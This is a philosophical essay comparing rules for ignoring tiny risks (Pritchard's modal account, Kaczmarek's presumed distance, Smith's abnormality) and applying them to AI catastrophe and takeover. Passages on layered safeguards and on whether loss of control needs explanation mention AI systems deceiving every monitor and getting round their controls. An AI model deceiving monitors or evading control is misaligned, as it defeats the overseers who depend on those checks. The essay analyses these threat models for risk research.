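The idea comes from a dispute about what risk is. In *Risk*, Pritchard (2015) rejects the standard view that risk is a matter of probability and proposes a modal account, based on what could easily have happened. His main example is a pair of bombs, which *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020) examines in detail. The first bomb goes off only if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery. The second goes off only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds against each explosion are 14 million to one. He still judges the lottery bomb far riskier, because it only needs a few coloured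 balls to fall in a certain way, whereas the second bomb needs much about the world to change.

The modal account turns this judgment into a definition of risk that doesn't use probability. It ranks possible worlds by their similarity to the actual world. The risk of an outcome depends on the most similar world in which it happens, and the more similar that world is, the higher the risk.

The bomb example is weak evidence that people think of risk this way. Ebert and colleagues asked 105 people in the UK about the two bombs. Most judged the risks equal, and about one in three thought the lottery bomb riskier. Many more people preferred to face the three-event bomb than the lottery bomb, but this may be because a lottery draw is easier to picture or because people didn't believe the stated odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 against a football result like the one in the example.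 If all three events were that unlikely and independent, the probability of the second explosion would be about 1 in 125 billion.

The modal account has a more serious problem when someone uses it to make a decision. No world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so anything true carries the maximum modal risk. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia. If the wall contains asbestos, the modal risk of asbestos is as high as it can be, and if it doesn't, the risk is lower. To judge the risk low, the person must already have judged that there is no asbestos. Similarly, calling the modal risk of an AI catastrophe low amounts to predicting that none will happen, which is little help to someone who doesn't know whether one will.

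Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts that every truth is maximally risky and defends the modal account anyway. Someone who gets shot was not safe from being shot, whatever the evidence suggested beforehand. Grossi also describes a man who has lived for over a month in a house with nuclear waste buried in the garden, at a level that kills within a month. He is at high risk of dying whether or not he suspects anything. Grossi endorses Pritchard's reply that the asbestos objection confuses the actual risk with a reasonable assessment of it on limited information. This is a fair defence of the modal account as a description of danger. But a person choosing what to ignore has only the reasonable assessment to go on, so a threshold rule needs a distance that they can judge from what they know or believe.

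### Far-Enough to Ignore

Kaczmarek therefore measures distance from a person's model of the world instead of from the world itself. While a coin is in the air, nobody knows whether it will land heads in the actual world, but a person can still compare each result with their understanding of physics, past events and what those events are leading to. The presumed distance of an outcome is how much that understanding would have to change for the outcome to occur. Ten heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but its presumed distance is tiny because coins land one way or the other all the time.

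His rule, Far-Enough to Ignore, says that a person making a fully rational decision "may ignore worlds whose presumed distance is great enough". It lets a person ignore the shifty man's promise to save people with an interdimensional spell, but not the warlord's bet on snow in Los Angeles. Promising to save more people wouldn't make the shifty man's offer harder to ignore, because the magic would be just as remote.

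Kaczmarek follows the philosopher David Lewis in counting changes to the laws of nature as the largest, and doesn't measure a change by how many beliefs it would disturb. If invisible goblins, and not gravity, pulled objects to the ground, most everyday beliefs would still be true, such as that rockets need fuel and bees pollinate flowers. But anyone who believed in gravity would be fundamentally confused about the world. An outcome can also be remote without breaking any law of nature. Someone who is really a brain in a vat may be right about physics but wrong about their history, their location and nearly everything around them.

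Kaczmarek offers no units for distance and concedes that philosophers have not settled how to compare the closeness of possible worlds. This makes his rule harder to check than Buffon's, because people who disagree about whether an outcome is "far enough" may have nothing to measure, whereas people who disagree about whether a probability is below 1 in 10,000 can at least look for better estimates. He also admits that a person's model may be badly wrong, as it was for people who feared sailing off the edge of the world. He thinks people may still act on a mistaken model, especially if their confidence in it fits their evidence.

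The rule gives different results for AI in the two models. The growth model already includes the systems that might cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe may be improbable, but it requires no change to the laws of nature and little change to anything else, so it is presumably close to how the world seems to work.

A takeover by AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything contradicts the plateau model's central claim, but it isn't obviously as remote as the spell. The claim that AI will level off is about a technology, and people often have to revise such claims without rethinking physics. Someone could argue that a takeover is more remote because a law of nature stops machines from exceeding human ability, but they would then have to defend that law. A terrorist attack that uses AI to cause mass death fits the plateau model without any revision, so even a person who is certain of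 that model can't use Far-Enough to Ignore to dismiss every AI catastrophe. A person unsure which model is true also needs a way to combine the distances under the two models.

### Abnormality

Smith replaces distance with abnormality, which depends on how much special explanation an outcome would need, given the evidence. He uses two examples to distinguish this from rarity. A poker player with three of a kind who loses to a better hand is unlucky, but the deal of the cards is enough to explain the loss. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have happened, such as a breakdown, a traffic jam or a diversion.

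Abnormality and presumed distance sometimes lead to different conclusions. Kaczmarek suspects that Smith's theory would permit a person to ignore the possibility of snow in Los Angeles, which they must count under Kaczmarek's own rule. Snow there would break no law of nature, but it would still call for some explanation. If Kaczmarek is right, an AI catastrophe is easier to dismiss as abnormal than as distant, because it could be abnormal without being anything like magic.

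Smith gives every proposition X a degree of abnormality, written ab(X), which is 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity. The most normal propositions have degree 0. Three axioms govern the degrees:

1. ab(W) = 0, where W is the proposition that is true in every possible world.
2. ab(∅) = ∞, where ∅ is a proposition that is true in no possible world.
3. ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y).

The third axiom, the rule for disjunctions, does most of the work. "X or Y" can be true only because X is true or because Y is true, so explaining either one is enough. The disjunction is therefore exactly as normal as its most normal member. Smith also defines the abnormality of X given Y:

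ab(X given Y) = ab(X and Y) − ab(Y)

This is the extra explanation that X needs once Y is already in place.

The threshold t is now a degree of abnormality. To evaluate an action A, a person drops every outcome whose abnormality given A is above t, rescales the probabilities of the rest and takes the average value as usual. Smith calls the result the normic de minimis expected utility of A, where "normic" refers to what is normal:

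NDEU(A) = sum over all O of [probability of O, given A and given that no outcome with abnormality above t occurs] × [value of O]

Abnormality decides which outcomes count, and probability decides how much weight they get.

In the earlier example, a company was deciding whether to release an AI system that could lead to a large benefit, a modest benefit or extinction. Extinction was valued at −1,000,000 and had a probability of 0.00005. If t is 2 and extinction has an abnormality of 3, the company may ignore it, and release is worth about 8. If extinction has an abnormality of 1, the company must count it, and release is worth about −42. Now suppose the probability of extinction rises to 0.05 and the probability of the large benefit falls by the same amount. As long as the abnormality of extinction stays at 3, the company may still ignore it, and release is worth about 7.9. By ordinary expected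 value, release would be worth about −50,000.

### The death lottery

The case for letting abnormality overrule probability rests largely on an example. Someone draws a ticket at random from a large number of blank tickets and one marked ticket, and an innocent person dies if the marked one is drawn. With enough tickets, the probability of a death is below any threshold, so a person using a probability threshold is allowed to ignore the risk. Smith finds ignoring it deeply objectionable. People willingly drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, despite a small risk of killing somebody on the way, but they would not put an innocent person through this lottery for the same painkillers, however many tickets it had.

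A probability threshold can't separate the two cases and may even favour the lottery. Suppose the drive has a 1 in 10 million probability of killing someone, the lottery has a billion tickets and the threshold is 1 in a million. The rule then ignores both deaths, and if the painkillers cost slightly less through the lottery, it ranks the lottery first.

Abnormality separates them. For the drive to kill someone, the brakes would have to fail, the driver would have to pass out or a person would have to run into the road. Drawing the marked ticket needs nothing of the kind, since it could come up as easily as any other. The axioms give the same result in three steps:

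1. Some ticket has to come up, so "ticket 1 or ticket 2 or … or ticket n" has abnormality 0.
2. The tickets are equally normal, so they all have the same degree.
3. The disjunction has the lowest degree of any ticket, which is the degree they all share. That degree is therefore 0.

The number of tickets makes no difference, so nobody may ignore the death.

A possible death can count in a decision without settling it. If relieving the headache is worth 1 and the death is worth −1,000,000, a one in a billion probability of death lowers the value of the lottery by only 0.001. To reject the lottery at every size, a person must treat the death as infinitely bad, or as worse the more tickets there are. The theory lets someone who values life infinitely refuse the lottery and still drive to the pharmacy.

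Another problem with Smith's rule is that it answers the mugger but doesn't solve the original puzzle, the St Petersburg game. A fair coin is as normal a random process as a fair lottery, so every run of tails before the first head has abnormality 0. A person using the rule therefore can't ignore any of the prizes, and the game's expected value is still infinite.

### Dividing outcomes without losing them all

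The main fault of naive discounting is that dividing an outcome finely enough can put every piece below the probability threshold. The disjunction rule prevents this. If an outcome is normal enough to count, then however it is divided, at least one part is exactly as abnormal as the whole and must count too. Some outcome therefore always remains on the list, and the formula always gives an answer.

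The earlier division of an AI catastrophe by the second and the data centre in which it starts brought each piece below even Monton's threshold. If a catastrophe is no more abnormal in one second or data centre than in another, every piece is as abnormal as the whole. A person must then count all the pieces or may ignore them all, however many there are.

Dividing an outcome into parts can still change the result when the parts differ in abnormality. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.05. Deliberate misuse accounts for 0.01 and has an abnormality of 1, while an unprompted takeover accounts for 0.04 and has an abnormality of 4. The threshold for ignoring outcomes is 2. The catastrophe has an abnormality of 1 and counts in full if it is listed as one outcome, but if the two parts are listed separately, only the misuse counts, with a probability of about 0.0104 after rescaling.

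Smith proves that such changes eventually stop. Once every outcome on the list contains only possibilities of a single degree, dividing the outcomes further doesn't change the value of any action. This gives a reason to stop at a particular list, which naive discounting lacked. But that list isn't necessarily the cautious one. In the example, the final list is the one that lets a person ignore four fifths of the danger.

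### Twenty roof supports and fifty safeguards

Smith ends his paper with a case he can't solve. An earthquake damages a building, and engineers put up 20 supports to hold the roof. The supports can only just bear the weight, so if any one fails, the roof collapses. The engineers have tested each support carefully, and the failure of any given one would be both improbable and abnormal.

The probabilities add up. If each support had a 1% probability of failing, independently of the others, the probability of a collapse would be

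1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Abnormality does not accumulate across possible failures. A collapse happens if any support fails, so by the disjunction rule it is exactly as abnormal as the failure of the weakest support. If a person may ignore that failure, they may ignore the collapse and move in.

The same structure can arise with AI. Suppose the growth model is true and a catastrophe will happen if any one of 50 safeguards fails, perhaps because each protects a different dangerous system. Each safeguard has a 0.001 chance of failing, independently of the rest, and an abnormality of 2. The threshold is 1. The chance of catastrophe is

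1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or nearly 1 in 20, but its abnormality is still 2, so a person may ignore it. Adding another thousand safeguards of the same kind would raise the chance to about 0.65 and leave the abnormality at 2.

One could set t high enough to make the catastrophe count, but Smith recognises that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason for a stricter threshold. He also argues that the case doesn't favour a probability threshold, since someone could divide the collapse into more specific outcomes that each fall below it. For the same reason, he rejects a mixed rule that lets a person ignore an outcome only if it is both improbable and abnormal. But that argument works only against a probability test applied to one outcome at a time. Tail discounting uses the total probability of getting something at least as bad, which division doesn't change. A mixed rule with this test would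 require the new resident to take into account a roof collapse with a probability of 0.18, though it would also have the other problems of tail discounting.

Safeguards in layers behave differently, because a catastrophe then requires all of them to fail. Rearranging Smith's formula for conditional abnormality gives

ab(X and Y) = ab(Y) + ab(X given Y).

If each of three layers' failures has an abnormality of 1 and needs its own explanation, their joint failure has an abnormality of 3. But if a single cause can defeat all three layers, such as an AI system able to deceive every monitor in the same way, explaining the first failure also explains the others, and the total is only 1. Someone who dismisses a catastrophe because it would take many failures therefore has to show that the failures would have separate causes.

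Some safeguards may also be more like lotteries than roof supports. If a filter is known to miss one dangerous request in 10,000, a miss is part of how it normally works and plausibly needs no more explanation than the draw of a marked ticket. The miss would then have an abnormality of 0, so nobody would be allowed to ignore it. The roof-support problem arises for safeguards that fail only when something goes wrong.

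### Whether risks add up

With the roof supports, small risks add up to a large one. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, argue that both the modal account and Smith's get this wrong even in very simple cases. They compare two bets on a die. One person must buy a burger if it lands on 6, and another if it lands on 5 or 6. The second person runs the greater risk, but the closest or most normal world in which they lose is no closer or more normal than the one in which the first person loses, so the risks are equal on both accounts. Hirvelä and Paterson also object that these accounts only rank risks, without measuring how much greater one is than another. This matters for the sums about layered safeguards, which make sense only if the sizes of the gaps between degrees of abnormality are meaningful.

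Ebert and colleagues had counted it as an advantage that risks measured by abnormality do not add up, because people often reason by checklist. A traveller who knows that the car is in good order and the roads are quiet concludes that there is little risk of being late. Courts similarly require each element of a crime to be proved separately beyond reasonable doubt. The researchers allow that such practices may need reform. They also describe a third bomb, triggered by six numbers between 1 and 99, at odds of about a billion to one. It seems safer than the first lottery bomb, yet an explosion is equally normal in both cases. They conclude that probability and abnormality are two legitimate kinds of risk, and that neither is suited to every purpose.

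Smith's decision rule uses both abnormality and probability, which answers part of the objection. The lottery bombs and the burger bets all have abnormality 0, so a person following the rule must count them all and weight them by probability. The billion-to-one bomb then matters less than the other bomb, and the second burger bet is worse than the first. The objection is much stronger for outcomes above the abnormality threshold, because the person ignores those whatever their probability.

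Hirvelä and Paterson propose a measure of risk that adds up possible worlds, giving less weight to more distant ones. They give each world a similarity score, divide it by the total of all the scores, and define an outcome's risk as the sum of the shares of the worlds where it happens. In one of their illustrations, five worlds score 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which total 3. An outcome that happens only in the two most distant worlds has a risk of 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.2. If it also happens in one of the worlds that score 0.7, its risk rises to 1.3 ÷ 3, or about 0.43. On this measure, an AI catastrophe with many remote causes could be a serious risk even if each cause was minor. A drawback is that the measure justifies ignoring small risks only as a convenience for busy people, not as a principle of rational choice.

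Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that a different interpretation of maximal risk avoids these criticisms "to an extent". Even if it does, the roof supports example still needs an answer, because it concerns what a person may leave out of a decision and not only which risks are greater.

### Treatable diseases, radon and the envoy's car

Lundgren and Stefánsson, who also criticise probability thresholds, object that Smith's rule permits people to ignore dangers they could easily prevent. Diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism are departures from how the body normally works, but they all have effective treatments, so it would be foolish to ignore them for being abnormal.

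Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A disease that is abnormal in someone without symptoms may be normal in someone with them. Lundgren and Stefánsson anticipate this reply and point to Lyme disease, which may show no symptoms early on. Smith then imagines booking a trip abroad when he has no fever, rash or known tick bite. He might have Lyme disease and be too ill to travel, but he thinks he may ignore that possibility when deciding. Finding a tick bite could change this, because his having the disease would then need less explanation. Developing a rash could also change it, because his *not* having the disease would then need more explanation, since something else would have to account for the rash.

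This is convincing for the trip, but Lundgren and Stefánsson's complaint was about cheap precautions. Suppose a simple blood test detects a serious disease that has no early symptoms. Whether to take the test depends on its cost, the probability of the disease and the benefit of treatment. A person who ignores the disease because it is abnormal never weighs these factors. Smith's rule permits, but does not require, skipping the test.

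Their other example is radon, a radioactive gas that building materials release, usually in minute amounts. Very high levels are abnormal and also the most dangerous, so the rule seems to let people ignore the worst cases. Smith replies that if a person knows only that building materials release little radon on average, a sample that releases a lot needs no special explanation, so they have to consider it. If someone had tested the sample thoroughly and found it safe, high levels would need explaining, and the person might then be allowed to ignore them. Statistics about a whole class of cases don't have the same effect as evidence about the particular case.

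He accepts that his rule can let people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and he thinks it should. He borrows an example in which a shopper chooses between two grocery shops. The route to one passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the probability of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. If the shopper has to count this, it may outweigh the prices and the length of the drive. So an outcome's severity alone doesn't mean that every decision must take it into account. The example supports ignoring an AI catastrophe only if the catastrophe resembles the collision, a freak accident in an activity that people understand well.

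### Would an AI catastrophe need special explanation?

On Smith's account, an outcome is more abnormal the more explanation it would need compared with its absence. One can reasonably argue either that an AI catastrophe would need more explanation than its absence or that it would not.

The argument that an AI catastrophe would be abnormal starts from how people usually deal with dangerous technology. Engineers test it, small accidents come before large ones and lead to repairs, and companies or governments can withdraw a product that goes wrong. For AI to kill most of humanity or take permanent control, all of these safeguards would have to fail and keep failing. Any survivors would want to know what had gone wrong, so the catastrophe, like the late bus, would need an explanation. Someone who takes this view can accept that the catastrophe is more probable than a fatal crash on the way to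 the pharmacy, since abnormality isn't a matter of probability. They can also reply that a detailed scenario doesn't make the catastrophe normal, just as describing how a car's brakes might fail doesn't make brake failure normal, because an outcome that needs a long explanation is abnormal in Smith's sense.

On the opposing view, continued human control is not the normal course of events. Suppose the growth model is true, so that AI systems outperform their supervisors across a broad range of tasks. Developers train these systems rather than writing each behaviour by hand, so they may not know what a system will do in circumstances it hasn't met. If people stayed in control of such systems indefinitely, that would itself need explaining. As in the Lyme disease example, evidence could bear on either outcome. Evidence that AI systems get round their controls would make a loss of control less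 puzzling, like the tick bite, while evidence that supervisors can't keep up would make continued control more puzzling, like the rash. And if training a powerful system is like drawing a ticket from a barrel that contains some dangerous ones, a bad draw needs no special explanation, so the catastrophe would have abnormality 0 however few the dangerous tickets.

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but like the low average level in the radon example, this is a fact about a class of past cases and doesn't by itself make an exception puzzling. Those past systems were also less capable than the ones in the growth model. A thorough safety test is better evidence, but only for the system tested, and only if that system would behave the same way outside the test. Drivers can do without a test before each trip because everyone understands how an ordinary drive goes. Nobody has a comparable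 understanding of systems that broadly exceed human ability, so it is hard to say which outcome would be the departure from normal.

Someone confident in the plateau model expects well-tested systems of modest ability, and the case for abnormality is much stronger for these. That person might reasonably regard it as abnormal for any particular system to help cause mass death. But if thousands are in use and a single failure would be enough, that person is in the same position as someone moving in under the 20 supports.

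## Averaging the distance over rival models of AI capability

Far-Enough to Ignore, Kaczmarek's rule that a person may ignore worlds at a great enough presumed distance, requires a single distance to compare with a cutoff. Someone certain of the plateau model has one for an AI takeover, but someone torn between the plateau model and the growth model has a large distance and a small one for the same takeover. Kaczmarek's own test cases show that averaging the two, the obvious way to get a single distance, can let a person ignore something they half expect to happen.

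### Expected distance and the device in the garage

Kaczmarek takes his rival models from physics. String theory and loop quantum gravity are competing explanations of how gravity works at the quantum scale. Many worlds that fit one of them break the laws of the other, so anyone who builds string theory into their model of the world has to treat those worlds as very far away. Kaczmarek doesn't know which theory is right, and so he doesn't know which worlds are far away. He therefore weights the presumed distance in each model by his credence in that model and adds up the results:

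expected distance of O = sum over all models M of [credence in M] × [presumed distance of O in M]

The formula has the same form as expected value, with distances in place of values.

To test it, he imagines that he has built a device in his garage. If string theory is true, turning it on destroys the world. If loop quantum gravity is true, nothing happens. His credence in each theory is 0.5. He puts the destruction of the world at a distance of 1 on string theory and, arbitrarily, 100 on loop quantum gravity. The expected distance is

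0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5.

As he puts it, "halfway to outlandish still seems pretty outlandish", so the rule might let him ignore the danger and turn the device on. That seems wrong when he thinks the device has an even chance of destroying the world.

The case is incomplete because Kaczmarek doesn't give a cutoff for it. With a cutoff of 50 he may ignore the danger, but with a cutoff of 100, which he uses in his other case, he has to count it. The distance of 100 on loop quantum gravity was also arbitrary. If it were 200, the average would be 100.5 and he could ignore the danger even with a cutoff of 100.

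### Three events and a cutoff of 100

Kaczmarek's other case has three possible events, three models and a stated cutoff of 100. The table gives each event's distance on each model, with the person's credence in that model in brackets.

| | Model 1 (0.49) | Model 2 (0.49) | Model 3 (0.02) | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| E2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| E3 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

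For E2 the sum is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 1 = 98.02. Kaczmarek's paper gives 98.2, but the error doesn't affect the result. E1 and E3 are beyond the cutoff and E2 is within it. Kaczmarek calls it bizarre that the person may therefore ignore E1 and E3 and treat E2 as certain, even though their credence in the only model that supports E2 is 0.02.

He introduces the case as one where a person may "bet the farm" on an event of arbitrarily low probability, and this follows from the algebra. Let q be the credence in Model 3, with the rest divided equally between the other two models. The expected distance of E2 is then 100 − 99q, which is below 100 for any q above zero. The expected distance of E1 and of E3 is 100.5 + 99.5q, which is above 100, so the person may stake everything on E2 even if q is one in a billion.

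This happens because E2 is moderately remote on both credible models, while E1 and E3 are each close on one and very remote on the other. Averaging therefore favours E2, even when the person is almost sure that one of those two models is true.

Averaging the distance also brings back the problem of dividing outcomes. Suppose the person lists "E1 or E3" as a single outcome. On each model, its distance is the smaller of the distances to E1 and E3, which is 1 on Model 1, 1 on Model 2 and 200 on Model 3. Its expected distance is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.98, which makes it far closer than E2. The person may therefore ignore E1 and E3 when they are listed separately, but must count "E1 or E3".

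Kaczmarek thinks the problem arises because serious theories about the world are often strange and often contradict each other on fundamental matters. He thinks that if physicists proved loop quantum gravity, people would soon regard string theory as absurd and not just mistaken, as happened with phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. So an outcome can be absurd on one credible theory and ordinary on another. He concludes that outlandishness can't be completely separate from probability, and revises his rule to account for how much credence the supporting models receive.

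### An AI takeover at a credence of 0.45

Kaczmarek doesn't apply these tests to AI, so the following figures are only an illustration. The catastrophe is a takeover by AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Its distance is 1 on the growth model, which already includes such systems, and 200 on the plateau model, which excludes them. The cutoff is 100. For a person with credence 0.45 in the growth model, the expected distance is

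0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 200 = 110.45,

so they may ignore the takeover.

This calculation doesn't include the chance of a takeover. If the growth model made a takeover 99% likely, the person's overall credence in one would be at least 0.45 × 0.99, or about 0.45. The expected distance would still be 110.45, so they could ignore a takeover even though they thought it almost as likely as not.

A terrorist attack that uses AI to cause mass death, by contrast, needs little change to either model. If its distance were 1 on the growth model and 5 on the plateau model, its expected distance would be at most 5 whatever probabilities a person gave the two models, so nobody could ignore it on these grounds. Averaging lets a person dismiss a catastrophe only if its distance is beyond the cutoff on at least one of their models.

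The figure of 0.45 is nothing special. Let c be the credence in the growth model, F the distance of a takeover on the plateau model (the far distance) and K the cutoff. The person may ignore the takeover when

c × 1 + (1 − c) × F > K,

which rearranges to

c < (F − K) ÷ (F − 1).

With K at 100, this gives the following limits.

| Far distance | May ignore if credence in growth is below | Credence in plateau that is enough |
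|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | Just under 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | Just under 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | Just under 0.01 |

In the last row, someone 98% confident that AI will broadly exceed human ability may still ignore a takeover, because the remaining 2% contributes 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 to the average. This is Pascal's mugging in reverse, with an enormous distance offsetting a tiny credence in the plateau model, as the mugger's enormous promised payoff offsets its tiny probability. If anything contrary to a law of nature counted as infinitely far away, then any nonzero credence in a law preventing machines from exceeding human ability would let someone ignore the takeover. Kaczmarek wanted a rule that one huge number could not swamp, and averaging distances doesn't provide it.

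Averaged probabilities are safer in this respect because the chance of a takeover can't be below zero in any model. With credence 0.45 in the growth model, the averaged probability is at least 0.45 times that model's chance of a takeover, whatever the plateau model implies, whereas expected distance has no comparable limit.

A defender of averaging could reply that the cutoff is too low, since the rule is meant for things like interdimensional spells. If a spell is at a distance of 10,000 and a takeover is at 200 even on the plateau model, a cutoff of 5,000 excludes the spell but not the takeover, whatever credence the plateau model gets. This reply is reasonable, and it means the argument against averaging doesn't show that a takeover is ignorable. But averaging is still a problem for people who accept that a takeover would be too far away to matter *if* the plateau model were true. They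 can't be sure that it is true, and averaging may still let them act as if they were.

The problem gets worse when the takeover is divided into more specific outcomes. Suppose that AI might exceed human ability either by scaling up present methods or through some new method. The person has credence 0.45 in each of these versions of the growth model and 0.10 in the plateau model. A takeover by scaled-up systems is at a distance of 1 on the scaling version and 200 on the other two models, so its expected distance is again 110.45. The same is true of a takeover by systems built with the new method. The person may therefore ignore both, even though they are 90% confident in one of the two kinds of growth. If the takeover is treated as a single outcome, its expected distance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 20.9, and they must count it. Kaczmarek first states his rule for possible worlds rather than broad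 outcomes, which favours treating the two kinds of takeover separately.

### Forecasts near the limits

Survey forecasts suggest which credences matter in practice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the survey's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is close to the growth model, though it leaves out physical work and limits cost.

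A person with credence 0.80 in growth gets an expected distance of 40.8 if the far distance is 200, and must count the takeover. If the far distance is 1,000, the expected distance is 200.8 and they may ignore it. The verdict changes at a far distance of 496. Two people could both agree with the median expert about AI and still reach opposite verdicts because one sets the far distance at 450 and the other at 550, on a model that both think is probably false.

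Shorter horizons give lower credences. In the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average put a 14% probability on a rapid scenario for 2030. In that scenario AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Because the 14% covers only growth by 2030, a person deciding about a precaution that would take effect in the 2040s can't use it as their credence in the growth model. Someone who did use 0.14 could ignore the takeover at any far distance above about 116.

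### What a distance of 200 means

The limits in the table assume that a distance of 200 is twice as far as 100. It isn't clear that distances between possible worlds can be measured in amounts like this. Grossi, for instance, calls an outcome risky if it happens in some close world, and riskier than another if the closest worlds where it happens are closer than any world where the other does. These definitions can rank outcomes by risk, but they don't provide distances that could be averaged.

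Suppose someone replaces every distance with its logarithm to base 10. The order stays the same, since a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The distance of 1 becomes 0, the distance of 200 becomes about 2.30 and the cutoff of 100 becomes 2. At a credence of 0.45 in growth, the expected distance is now

0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 2.30 = 1.27,

which is well below the cutoff. The person who could ignore the takeover must now count it, though nothing has changed in their beliefs about AI or in which outcomes they regard as more remote.

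Squaring the distances also preserves the order, but it moves the result in the opposite direction. For each scale, the table shows the credence in growth below which a person may ignore the takeover.

| Far distance | Original scale | Logarithms | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |

Averaging therefore requires a reason to prefer one scale over the others, and it requires the same scale in every model. Halving all the distances on the plateau model would leave every comparison within that model unchanged, but it would cut the takeover's distance from 200 to 100 and the expected distance at credence 0.45 from 110.45 to 55.45.

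Philosophers have met the same difficulty in two neighbouring fields. One studies how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends averaging an action's value over rival moral theories, but only when each theory measures value on an interval scale, so that the sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful, and when values can be compared across theories. Kaczmarek's proposal would need similar conditions, and he gives no reason to think that distances meet them.

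The other field is ranking theory, a formal account of how firmly people believe and disbelieve things, whose axioms have the same form as Smith's axioms for abnormality. *Ranking Theory* (Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn) describes how to measure a person's ranks from the way their beliefs change when they give up several of them in turn. If the changes follow the theory's laws, they fix the ranks up to a multiplier, much as a length is fixed up to the choice of metres or feet. This is progress, because it rules out rescaling the ranks by taking logarithms. But each person's ranks have their own multiplier, so comparing ranks between people raises a problem like that of comparing how much two people enjoy something. Distances measured separately within the growth model and the plateau model would have no common unit either.

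According to *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, the modal account makes any radical change a low risk by definition, because a transformed world is very unlike the actual one, and people worried about AI safety would hardly accept that an existential risk from AI is low for that reason. Presumed distance avoids this objection if a person applies it strictly, because it measures change to their understanding of the world rather than to the world itself, and someone who accepts the growth model already expects upheaval. If they confused the two and assigned the takeover a distance of 90 on the growth model because life afterwards would be so different, they could ignore it whenever their credence in that model was below (200 − 100) ÷ (200 − 90), or about 0.91, even with the far distance at only 200.

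### Taking the nearest distance

One way to avoid averaging is to use an outcome's smallest distance on any model the person gives some credence to. This rule only requires that distances can be ranked across models, so taking their logarithms or squares makes no difference as long as the cutoff changes in the same way. The rule also handles the earlier cases well. The garage device destroying the world is at a distance of 1 on string theory, so it counts. E1, E2 and E3 are each at a distance of 1 on some model, so they all count. However people divide their credence, an AI takeover counts for anyone who gives the growth model any.

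Unfortunately the mugger counts too. Kaczmarek allows that magic and causation between dimensions are genuine possibilities. Someone who agrees has a little credence in a model where spells work, and on that model the shifty man's rescue of a quadrillion people may need no change at all. Its nearest distance is then 1, so the person can't ignore it. If their credence that he will succeed is one in a billion, his offer is worth

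0.000000001 × 1,000,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives

on average, and they should hand over their pocket change. A rule that counts whatever is close on some barely credible model excludes almost nothing, and it gives an AI takeover no better standing than the spell.

### The lowest sum

Kaczmarek suspects that his account handles uncertainty about what is normal better than Smith's does. Smith doesn't discuss rival models, but his axioms for abnormality already imply a way to combine them, and it avoids the failures described above. Suppose that exactly one of the growth model and the plateau model is true. A takeover then happens either with growth or with a plateau. By the disjunction rule, its abnormality is the lower of the abnormalities of those two combinations. By the formula for conditional abnormality, each combination is as abnormal as the model plus whatever the takeover adds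 once the model is in place. So

ab(takeover) = the lowest, over all models M, of [ab(M) + ab(takeover given M)].

The rule has the same structure as the calculation of an averaged probability. Kern-Isberner and colleagues explain that multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks, and adding probabilities corresponds to taking the minimum rank. But they warn against treating ranks as disguised probabilities.

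The figures below are invented, and the threshold for ignoring outcomes is 2.

| Outcome and model | Abnormality of the model | Abnormality added by the outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, growth model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Takeover, plateau model | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Spell works, model with magic | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Spell works, model without magic | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The lowest sum is 1 for the takeover, so the person must count it, and 10 for the spell, so they may ignore the mugger. The nearest-distance rule can't separate these cases because it ignores how strange the model with magic is in itself.

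Both AI models have an abnormality of 0 in the table. In ranking theory, a rank of 0 for both a claim and its denial represents suspended judgment, so these values naturally describe someone undecided between growth and a plateau. The takeover's lowest sum then comes from the growth model, so raising its abnormality on the plateau model, even from 4 to 4,000, can't make it ignorable. In Kaczmarek's three-event case, if Models 1 and 2 have an abnormality of 0 and the events they support are normal on them, E1 and E3 both count and the person can't treat E2 as certain.

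The rule also answers an objection in *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* that an abnormal event may need no special explanation in an abnormal situation. For instance, a takeover might need little explanation once AI systems far exceed human ability. The sum allows for this by adding to the abnormality of the situation only the further abnormality of the event.

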